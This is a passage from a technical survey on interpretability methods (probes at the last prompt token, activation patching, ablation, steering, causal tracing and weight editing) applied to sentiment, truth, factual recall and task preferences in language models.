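A trained probe might still detect harmfulness at the last prompt token, because the clusters show only the main difference at each position. A state can be closest to the "accepted" cluster and still differ from harmless cases along another direction. For example, Zou and colleagues' harmfulness scores still separated harmful from harmless instructions when the model complied with most of the harmful ones.

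*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) trained separate probes at 20 evenly spaced positions, from the start of the user's message to the end of the prompt, to predict whether the model would refuse. In all the models tested, the probes did poorly through most of the prompt and improved sharply near the end.

### Predicting properties of a whole reply

A warm tone or a refusal often shows in the first few words of a reply. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested whether the state that produces a reply's first token also predicts properties that appear later. They used eight Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, half of them chat models and half base models, and six properties:

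| Property of the reply | Task | Guessing | Where probes did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| length | answer an ordinary request | – | middle layers |
| number of reasoning steps | solve a mathematics problem | – | middle layers |
| which of four animals appears | continue a story with a new animal | 25% | late layers |
| which of five options the model picks | explain first, then answer | 20% | late layers |
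| whether the answer is right | answer a hard question | 50% | all but the first few layers |
| whether its verdict on a claim is true | discuss the claim, then agree or disagree | 50% | all but the first few layers |

The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. The predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones in the chat models and less strongly in the base models. Probes for the other four properties beat guessing in both kinds of model. The paper plots these scores but doesn't give exact figures in its text. Dong and colleagues used separate texts for training, validation and testing, which limits the bias from choosing the best layer.

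Probes trained on one dataset were less accurate on another, such as a different set of mathematics problems, but still did better than guessing, so they hadn't only learned the quirks of one dataset. Increasing probe size beyond 8 to 32 hidden units, depending on the property, made little difference, which makes it less likely that the probes were doing complicated computations of their own.

Dong and colleagues interpret the results as planning, but a simpler explanation is that the probes detect features of the prompt. A request for an essay leads to a longer reply than a request for a date, and hard problems take more steps. The researchers always chose the most probable next token, so each prompt determined its reply. A probe could therefore predict the reply by detecting the kind of request, even if the model had planned nothing.

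A useful control would predict the same properties from word counts in the prompt, or from the hidden states of a different language model. If these predictions were as accurate, the probe results would not be evidence that the model plans its reply. Dong and colleagues compared the probes with guessing and with the model's own estimates of its reply length, which were poor, but neither comparison rules out that the probes rely on information in the prompt text.

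When a model samples its words at random, the same prompt can lead to many replies, all starting from the same state at the last prompt token. That state can make some replies more likely than others, but it can't determine which one the model will write.

The state probably doesn't contain much of the exact wording either. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict words further ahead in continuations of general text. In each of three models, the probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. Broad properties such as tone or length are easier to predict, because many different wordings share them.

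The last prompt token also contains information about the text that isn't needed to predict the first word of the reply. Yu and colleagues probed models' judgements of responsibility and blame after step-by-step reasoning, and repeated the test at the end of the prompt. Averaged over models, properties and layers, the probes were right 73.8% of the time there, compared with 71.1% just before the final rating. Before the model had written any reasoning, they could detect, for example, whether a person had acted intentionally. But the model's later judgement depends on this information, so the result doesn't show whether the last token reflects the text or the coming reply.

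### The same text with a different instruction

If the last token's state described only the text, changing the instruction would barely change it. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, tested this by keeping the texts or images fixed and changing the question. One of their datasets has 1,920 short stories that vary in topic and emotion. For each story, they recorded the last prompt token's state once with a question about its topic and once with one about its emotion.

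In three language models and three models that also process images, changing the question had a small effect on the states in early layers and a large effect in late layers. The squared distance between the states for the two questions, relative to the size of the states, rose from 0.01 or less to between 0.1 and 1. In the top layers, the states also grouped much more clearly by the property the question was about.

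How this affects a probe depends on the kind of change. Let h be the state with the topic question and h′ the state with the emotion question. If the new question only adds a constant vector b, so that h′ = h + b, then for any reading vector v

h′ · v = h · v + b · v

Every story's score moves by the same amount, so the ranking of the stories stays the same. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that a constant shift like this explained the largest share of the change. But a shift can't make stories with the same emotion move closer together. To reproduce that grouping, they needed a map that also mixes dimensions, h′ = M h + b, where M is a matrix. The score is then

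h′ · v = h · (Mᵀv) + b · v

With the new question, the old reading vector v ranks the stories as Mᵀv would have ranked them with the old question. A happiness probe trained with one question could therefore measure something other than happiness when the question changes, particularly in late layers. When the researchers replaced the state at one layer with the transformed state, the model's answers also shifted towards answering the new question.

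The problem also affects how researchers find the direction. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, looked for a direction that represents whether a model is being tested. Noël worded the same tasks in 36 ways, each contrasting a prompt that announces a test with one that suggests ordinary use. At the last token, directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.98. When the wording changed, the similarity fell to 0.35.

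Asking a model about its mood can also change the probe's score. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes to detect moods such as happiness, using replies that eight chat models wrote in a happy or sad tone. During conversations, they asked each model to rate its own happiness from 0 to 9. They compared the probe scores at the token where the answer begins with the scores at the same position when the user's real next message replaced the question.

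The rating question moved the scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply moved them just as much, so the effect didn't depend on mentioning mood. The rating question also changed how conversations ranked, so subtracting a constant wouldn't correct the scores. Scores at the start of consecutive replies normally had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation between scores at the start of the rating and the start of the next ordinary reply was only 0.12.

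These probes measured the tone of the model's replies rather than happiness in the user's text, so the result doesn't contradict the accuracy that Zou and colleagues got by asking about a text. But it means that adding a question may change what the score measures.

### When the text and the reply disagree

One objection is that the distinction rarely matters in practice, because happy messages usually get happy replies. If the text's happiness and the reply's happiness correlate at 0.9 in ordinary conversations, a score that measures only the reply's happiness will also correlate at 0.9 with the text's, so it would look like a good measure of the text.

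Cases where the text and the coming reply differ are often the ones a monitor needs to catch, such as a cheerful message about an overdose or a harmful request that the model is about to accept. Tests on typical conversations include too few of these cases to show how a probe will behave in them, so researchers need prompts that vary the text and the reply independently.

Suppose that a happiness score at the last prompt token has these averages for four kinds of prompt:

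| Message | Upbeat reply | Serious reply |
|---|---|---|
| cheerful | 8 | 3 |
| gloomy | 7 | 2 |

Typical conversations would mostly fall in the top left and bottom right cells, and the 6-point gap between those cells could come from the message or the reply. With all four cells, we can separate the two effects. Changing only the reply moves the score by 5 points and changing only the message moves it by 1, so the score in this example mostly measures the reply.

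Some real prompts differ in tone from the replies they call for, though this is less common. The overdose message, for example, is cheerful but calls for a serious reply. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' eight prompts, a user complained about having to write another boring report, and Claude answered cheerfully that boring reports are still worth doing well. Zhao and colleagues tested the same kind of mismatch for harmfulness, using cases where the model mistakenly accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. In both studies, the last prompt token mainly reflected the coming reply.

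The distinction matters less when the prompt asks how much of the concept is in the text, because the correct reply then matches the text. The score can still follow a wrong answer, as Zou and colleagues' experiment with misleading hints suggests.

When the prompt contains no question, the end of the user's words is a better place to measure the text than the chat markers after them. But measuring there doesn't completely separate the text from the reply. In the eight emotion prompts, the scores at the user's full stop still had a correlation of 0.59 with the reply.

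## Interventions that test where the model uses a concept

A probe can predict the reply from hidden states at the end of a prompt even when those states don't influence the reply, so probes alone can't show what the model uses. To test that, researchers have to change the states while the model is running.

### Patching one state at a time

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used it to find where Llama-2 models represent whether a statement is true. Their prompt contained two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled one: "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. The procedure has four steps:

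1. Run the Toronto prompt and save the hidden state at every layer and position.
2. Run the Chicago prompt, but at one layer and position, overwrite the state with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and record log p(TRUE) − log p(FALSE).
4. Repeat for every other layer and position.

The more a patch raises this difference, the more the state at that location influences the answer.

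In the 13-billion-parameter model, patches had an effect in three parts of the grid. The first was the city's name, and the second was the statement's last word and the full stop after it. The third held the answer, since applying the output layer to those states gave words such as "true" and "True". The states at "Canada" and the full stop affected the answer even though the two prompts share these tokens. Marks and Tegmark suggest that these states represent whether the whole statement is true.

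They then read truth at the full stop, at layer 15 of this model. When they used the statement's last word instead, the main differences between states sometimes reflected which word it was. For example, statements ending in "China" formed their own cluster whether or not they were true. The full stop avoids this problem because it has the same embedding in every statement.

### Changing a single direction

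Patching a whole state transfers everything in it, so it can't show which part of the state mattered. Other interventions change only the component along one direction. Let v be a direction of length 1, h the current state and h′ the state from another prompt:

patching along v: h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

ablation along v: h − (h · v) v

steering along v: h + c v

Suppose each state has two numbers, the first for sentiment and the second for everything else, so v = (1, 0). A happy text has the state h = (4, 3) and an unhappy one has h′ = (−2, 5).

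| Intervention on the happy text | New state |
|---|---|
| patching the whole state | (−2, 5) |
| patching along v | (−2, 3) |
| ablation along v | (0, 3) |
| steering with c = −3 | (1, 3) |

A direction v can pass an ablation test and fail a steering test, or the reverse, because ablation tests whether the model needs the information along v, while steering tests whether extra information along v can change the output.

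In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) steered GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. They gave the model a positive film review that breaks off at "I thought the movie was just very". They then multiplied a sentiment direction by a negative number c, added the result to the first layer's states, and let the model continue the review. The continuations gradually became more critical as c decreased, and were extremely negative by c = −17.

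### Sentiment at commas, full stops and names

The main result of the same work is that models gather sentiment at tokens with no sentiment of their own, such as commas, full stops and names, and that later positions use what is stored there. Tigges and colleagues, who were the first to show this, call it the summarization motif. The last token can therefore get sentiment from these tokens as well as by attending directly to emotional words such as "loved".

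To find a sentiment direction, they first recorded the states at the adjectives in short artificial reviews, each with an adjective and a verb that were both positive or both negative. Five methods gave similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 in the first layer of GPT-2 small.

They then tested the directions on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model by patching along them between positive and negative texts. The table shows how often this reversed the model's judgement at the best layer for each method. The natural texts are phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews.

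| How the direction was found | Artificial reviews | Natural reviews |
|---|---|---|
| trained to change the answer when patched | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| difference between averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| two clusters (k-means) | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

All five methods did far better than a random direction, but only the one trained on the effect of patching reversed more than half of the judgements on natural reviews. Transfer from artificial to natural reviews tended to work best near the middle of the model, whereas we would expect a direction that only marked positive and negative words to work best in the first layers.

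The score at a word also changes across layers as the model incorporates context. In "You never fail", the score at "fail" starts negative and becomes positive after a few layers. In GPT-2 small, the sign changed between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of 27 negated examples, depending on the method used to find the direction.

Tigges and colleagues traced how sentiment reaches the last token in GPT-2 small by looking at which attention heads affected the answer. The artificial reviews ended with "Conclusion: This movie is". Some heads moved sentiment from the adjective and verb directly to the last token. Others moved it to the word "movie" in the conclusion, and the last token then attended to that word. Patching the two main heads that write to "movie" changed the result by only 7% and 4%, so most of the sentiment probably moved directly to the last token.

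On a harder task, the model relied more on intermediate tokens. Tigges and colleagues gave a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model short stories about two people with opposite feelings about parties. In one, John hates parties, Mary loves them, both are invited to a gala, and the prompt ends with "John feels very". The model should prefer "nervous" to "excited". Important heads at the second "John" and at "feels" attended mostly to the comma after "John hates parties". The last token then attended to "John" and "feels". So some of the information went from the phrase to the comma, then to the repeated name or "feels", and then to the last token.

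The next experiment measured how much information about the preferences the commas hold. The researchers replaced the information that attention heads take from the phrases or commas with information from a story where the preferences were reversed. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model couldn't avoid the changed commas by attending elsewhere. The table shows how much the difference between the scores for the correct and incorrect words changed.

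| What they patched | Change |
|---|---|
| phrases and their commas | −75% |
| phrases only | −38% |
| commas only | −37% |

Two commas therefore mattered as much as the phrases before them. In a variant where the preferences ended in full stops, the importance of the full stops depended on distance. The researchers added irrelevant text after each preference, such as a description of John's red hat, and compared the effects of patching the full stops and patching the phrases.

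| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 irrelevant tokens, the full stops had a larger effect than the phrases. We can't tell from the ratio whether the full stops became more influential or the phrases less so.

Tigges and colleagues also tested ablation on natural reviews. They chose reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy to 62%. Since guessing gives 50%, this removed 38 / 50 = 76% of the accuracy above chance. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, a loss of 18 / 50 = 36% by the same measure. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

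By this measure, commas accounted for nearly half of the effect of the sentiment direction. Their share was about a quarter when measured by the difference between the scores for "positive" and "negative", which fell by 71% when the researchers ablated the direction at every token and by 18% when they ablated it only at commas. Either share is large for tokens that express no sentiment, especially since the researchers did not specifically choose commas at the end of phrases that do.

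### Does punctuation play this role in newer models?

Results in later models are mixed. Marks and Tegmark found a similar pattern for truth in Llama-2, though the pattern depended more on context in the largest model.

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer short logic puzzles with true, false or unknown. They then set the hidden states at a given layer to zero, either at the full stops and question mark or at all the remaining tokens. Punctuation counts as necessary at that layer if the model fails without it, and as sufficient if the model succeeds with only the punctuation left. It was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, in one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and in none of Gemma's.

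Even the GPT-2 result may overstate the role of punctuation. The question mark was necessary and sufficient in the last five layers, but in the example puzzle it is also the last token of the prompt. The last token's state should matter in those layers whatever the token is.

A less disruptive test in the same work replaced only the state at the first full stop with the state from another puzzle. At layer 4 of DeepSeek, this made the model answer as if it had read the other puzzle's first sentence in about 60% of cases, compared with about 20% at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but it was very small in Gemma. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, patching the whole first sentence became much less effective at about the same depth, as we would expect if the sentence's content had moved to the full stop.

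Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, deleted commas and common words such as articles from prompts. This consistently lowered scores on a general-knowledge test and a long-text test, even when they deleted only irrelevant tokens. But deleting tokens also changes the text, so the lower scores don't show that the model had stored anything at those tokens.

For emotions, patching in newer models has focused more on the last tokens. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that patching was most effective at layer 10 of the 16 layers in Llama 3.2 1B. The peak was the same whether the researchers patched one, three or five layers at once. Keeman patched states between scenes with different emotions, such as rage and grief, and shifted the model's prediction in all 17 pairs. With so few pairs, the true success rate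 could be as low as 82%. Keeman concludes that patching transfers emotional significance in general rather than a specific emotion.

### How a fact reaches the last token

Studies of factual recall traced in more detail how information reaches the last token. The best-known ones, from 2022 and 2023, used GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Later work has changed some of their conclusions.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching called causal tracing. They added random noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject so that the model could no longer give the right answer, then restored clean states to see which brought it back. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The results pointed to the last token of the subject, here the end of "Needle",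 and to the feedforward steps that produce its state. To check this, they developed ROME, which changes a fact by editing the weights of one feedforward step. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject in middle layers.

Causal tracing shows which states can restore the answer but not when their information moves to the last position. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested when it moves by blocking attention between chosen positions. They set the attention score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding attention weight zero. If the last token gives three earlier tokens the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first changes them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4, because the softmax makes the remaining weights sum to one.

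Geva and colleagues gave each model about 1,200 prompts like "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They blocked the last token from attending either to the subject, "Beats Music", or to the other words, which express the relation, in several neighbouring layers at a time. The probability of the answer fell by 35% to 45% when they blocked the relation, and by up to 60% when they blocked the subject, which had its effect at later layers.

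These and other tests suggest that the model recalls a fact in three steps. Early layers add facts about the subject to the state at its last token. The relation then moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right fact from the subject's state. Attention heads carried out this last step in about 70% of the cases examined.

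Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, found the same order at the last token of Mistral-7B by copying that token's state from one prompt into another, for example from a prompt about the capital of France into one about a different property of Japan. In layers 4 to 15, the state influenced the answer only through the relation. From layer 16 on, it carried both the relation and the subject.

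| Last layer copied | Model names the capital of Japan | Model names the capital of France |
|---|---|---|
| 9–17 | 88.3% | 3.5% |
| 18–32 | 3.3% | 94.1% |

The countries are illustrative, but the percentages are the averages for prompts about capitals. States copied from layers up to the middle of the model contained the question "which capital?" but not the country, while states copied from later layers contained the answer. If the happiness prompt works the same way, the state at "is" might represent the question about happiness several layers before it represents the amount. This would help explain why the last token gives poor readings in early layers, even though it can attend to the whole text.

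Later studies support parts of this account and qualify others:

- *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeats the blocking experiment with prompts in English and other languages, and finds that the subject and relation reach the last token in layers 10 to 20 in both cases.
- *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more than the feedforward steps at the subject's last token. The important position is the same, but a different component does the work.
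- *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many causal traces lack the claimed pattern. Edits with ROME also transfer poorly to synonyms and to reversed versions of the same fact, so they may change an association between words more than a piece of knowledge.

### A preference stored at the end of the user's turn

The turn-boundary tokens of a chat prompt can also store information that later positions use. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They offered each model pairs of tasks, recorded which task it chose to carry out, and used these choices to score each task. They then used ridge regression to predict each task's score from the model's hidden states when the prompt contained only that task.

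On new tasks, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 on topics left out of the probes' training data. The probes also did better than probes trained on vectors from a separate text-embedding model, so the content of the tasks probably doesn't explain the whole result.

The choice of turn-boundary token hardly affected the reading. In Gemma, the marker that ends the user's turn, the marker for the assistant's role and the last prompt token gave correlations within 0.01 of one another. Averaging over the task's tokens gave a clearly lower correlation. In Qwen, the two later positions were slightly better than the end-of-turn marker.

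Gilg and colleagues read Gemma at layer 32 of 62, which gave the best result at the end-of-turn marker, but steering worked best at layer 23. They added the preference direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other, at a strength of up to 6% of the average length of a state. This moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 0.01 to 0.99. Random directions of the same strength had no effect.

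Token position partly explains the difference between layers 23 and 32, because the researchers read at the end-of-turn marker but steered at the task tokens. To test the marker itself, they gave Gemma the same two tasks in both orders and copied the marker's state from one prompt into the other. The table shows how often this reversed Gemma's choice.

| Layer patched | Choices reversed |
|---|---|
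| up to 24 | almost none |
| 25–27 | rising |
| 28–34 | more than half |
| 35 and above | almost none |

So the best layer for reading the marker is among the layers where patching the marker works. This is consistent with the model evaluating the tasks at their own tokens, storing the choice at the marker, and later moving it to the positions that produce the reply.

The stored choice seems to encode both the preferred task and its position in the prompt. Patching the marker's state at all layers reversed about 84% of choices in a set of 200 prompts. When the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, patching still reversed 31% of choices, which suggests that the state partly encodes "choose the task in this place". When they kept the tasks but changed the labels from A and B to 1 and 2, patching reversed 75%, so most of the effect depended on which task the model preferred.

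This patching result is causal evidence that a formatting token can hold information about the coming reply, whereas the emotion scores at the colon in Claude were only suggestive. The result doesn't show that the last prompt token plays the same role, because the patched marker comes several tokens earlier in Gemma's chat format.

### Why reading and intervening can favour different places

In Gemma, a probe could still read preferences at the end-of-turn marker well after layer 35, but changing the state there no longer affected the choice. This is partly because the change comes too late for later positions to use it, as with late changes at "March" in Haim and McNamee's calendar prompts.

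The choice of direction also matters, since von Rütte and colleagues found that the most accurate probe isn't always the best for steering. Marks and Tegmark trained two kinds of probe on statements about cities, then used the probes' directions to make the model treat false statements about Spanish words as true, and true ones as false. They intervened at the ends of the statements. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model became as confident as it was about statements that really had the other truth value.

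| Llama-2 model | Direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 13B | difference between averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 70B | logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 70B | difference between averages | 0.58 | 0.89 |

In the 13B model, intervening along the difference between averages had several times the effect of intervening along the logistic regression direction, although both directions classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Logistic regression can improve its classification by tilting its direction to cancel other features that overlap with truth, but this moves it away from the direction the model uses for truth. The gap was much smaller in the 70B model, so its size also depends on the model.

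A strong effect doesn't prove that a direction represents the intended concept, either. A direction computed only from the difference between average activations on likely and unlikely text shifted the 13B model's answers from false to true with an effect of 0.70. Truth and likelihood were strongly correlated in the Spanish statements, so the model could have responded to likelihood.

Models can also hold information in several directions at once. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction from every token of Gemma, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same, even at the layer where steering worked best. Removing random directions changed more choices, for unclear reasons. So adding to a direction can change a model's choice even if the model doesn't need that direction to choose. In Qwen, at a layer where the probe's correlation was 0.95, steering moved the probability of a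 choice by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Strengths up to 40 times greater didn't help much, though this pilot used only ten pairs of tasks.

Editing weights raises the same problem. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether causal tracing identifies the best layer for changing a fact. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they compared how much of the right answer came back when they restored the states at a layer with how well ROME could replace the fact by editing that layer. If tracing identifies the best layer to edit, facts whose answers recover more at a layer should be easier to edit there.

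At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Edits at layer 6 succeeded even for facts that seemed to be stored elsewhere.

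ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain within most layers. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects how badly edits work at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets. Tracing predicted success better when they made the editing task more like tracing, so that the edit had to restore the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success much better than tracing did.

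Tracing finds states that carry a fact during one run, while editing changes weights so that the model produces a new answer. An edit may work by overriding the old fact at a layer that didn't originally supply it.

### States outside the normal range

Interventions can create states that the model never produces on its own. If the output then changes, the cause might be damage to the model rather than a change in the concept. Tigges and colleagues raise this worry about their own steering experiment.

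The risk depends on the intervention. Setting a state to zero is drastic, because no ordinary text produces a state of all zeros. In Chauhan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 did well at layer 4 when only the question mark kept its state. But it did badly when every token except the full stops kept its state. The extra tokens should have given the model more information, so this result may partly reflect how GPT-2 handles an unnatural mixture of states.

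Patching uses states that the model produced, but it can put them in a context where they could not normally occur. When the state after "Toronto is in Canada" is patched into a prompt about Chicago, the earlier tokens still describe Chicago. Matching the two prompts closely keeps this conflict small, and patching along only one direction changes less of the state.

The size of a steering change is better measured against the natural variation in scores along the direction v than against the state's length, though researchers often use the length. Suppose states have a length of 100 and their scores along v have a standard deviation of 2. Steering with 6% of the length moves the score by 6, or three standard deviations, although the state as a whole barely changes. Marks and Tegmark avoided this problem by scaling each direction so that it moved the average false statement to the average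 true one, as judged by the probe.

Several checks can show whether a result depends on damage to the model. In the experiments on sentiment and preferences, random directions of the same size had almost no effect on the output, so damage alone can't explain the results of steering. A random direction is an imperfect control, though, because it may miss every direction that the model responds to. Gilg and colleagues also had another language model judge whether Gemma's text remained coherent. They kept to strengths of 6% or less because coherence declined above that, but they chose this limit after seeing the results.

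Repeating a test with a different kind of intervention also helps. Tigges and colleagues had found their main sentiment direction by training it to change the model's answers, which could have produced a direction that works when patched but that the model barely uses in normal processing. So they replaced the whole state at each comma with the average state of commas in the dataset. Accuracy on the natural reviews fell by 19%, almost the same as the 18% drop from removing the sentiment direction at commas. The second test doesn't use the trained direction, so flaws in that direction can't explain why the commas mattered.
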